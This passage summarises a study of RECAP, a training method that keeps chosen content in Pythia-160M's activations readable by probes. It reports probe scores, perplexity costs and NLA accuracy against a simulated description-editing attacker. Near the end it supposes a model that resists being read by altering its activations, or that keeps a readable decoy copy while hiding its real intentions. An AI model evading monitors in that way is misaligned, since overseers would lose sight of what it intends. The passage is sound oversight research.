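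To check that the model had not just learned an encoding that only its original predictors could decode, Dingeto discarded those predictors and tested with new probes. In artificial stories and market scenes, where every fact was known, the new probes recovered all the chosen content that an activation could hold. NLAs trained on these models also described this content correctly almost every time.

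A more realistic test used Pythia-160M, a small open model with 160 million parameters. The score in the table is the chance that a probe ranks a case where the word was present above one where it was absent, so guessing would give 0.5. The other measure is the increase in prediction error, in nats. An increase of 0.01 nats raises perplexity, which is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between, by about 1%.

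| Content chosen to stay readable | Probe score | Cost in nats | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77–0.80 | – | – |
| 64 words | 0.97–0.99 | 0.010 | About 1% |
| 512 words | 0.97–0.99 | 0.14–0.20 | About 15–22% |

The harm to the model's performance was too small to distinguish from zero with 64 words but substantial with 512, perhaps because the model has only 768 numbers per activation in which to keep everything. An early attempt with 512 words failed because most of the words are absent from any given passage. The predictors got a low error by always predicting "absent", and the new probes found nothing readable. Giving present and absent cases equal weight solved this.

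NLAs benefited less than probes did. When an NLA's description of the RECAP-trained Pythia included a claim that a chosen word had occurred, the claim was correct 44% of the time, compared with 6% for the ordinary version, but the NLA still left out most of the words that were there. The probes were more useful for catching the NLA's mistakes, and flagged 93% of its false claims about chosen words. They also worked when a simulated attacker replaced true words in a description with false ones, choosing the changes least likely to affect the NLA's rebuilding score. The probes scored 0.95 at detecting these false words on the RECAP model and 0.51, about chance, on the ordinary one.

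That attacker could edit only the description. A model that resisted being read would change the activations that the probes read, and Dingeto did not test this. The method also shows only that the content is stored. Altering the chosen content in the activations barely changed the model's behaviour, so the model could in principle keep a copy that the probes can read and use something else for its computation.

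Once the predictors were removed, readability declined within a few hundred steps of further training. Repeating the readability training periodically preserved it, using about a tenth of the compute that continuous readability training would take.

The largest obstacle to finding secrets is that developers have to know what they want to keep readable and label it correctly. Probes did no better with the RECAP model than with the ordinary one on words outside the list. It is easy to label whether a word appeared in a text, but nobody has a collection of activations reliably labelled with what a model secretly intended. Developers could plant intentions in test models and train on those, as in the auditing experiments, but it is unclear whether a model trained this way would also keep unplanted intentions readable.
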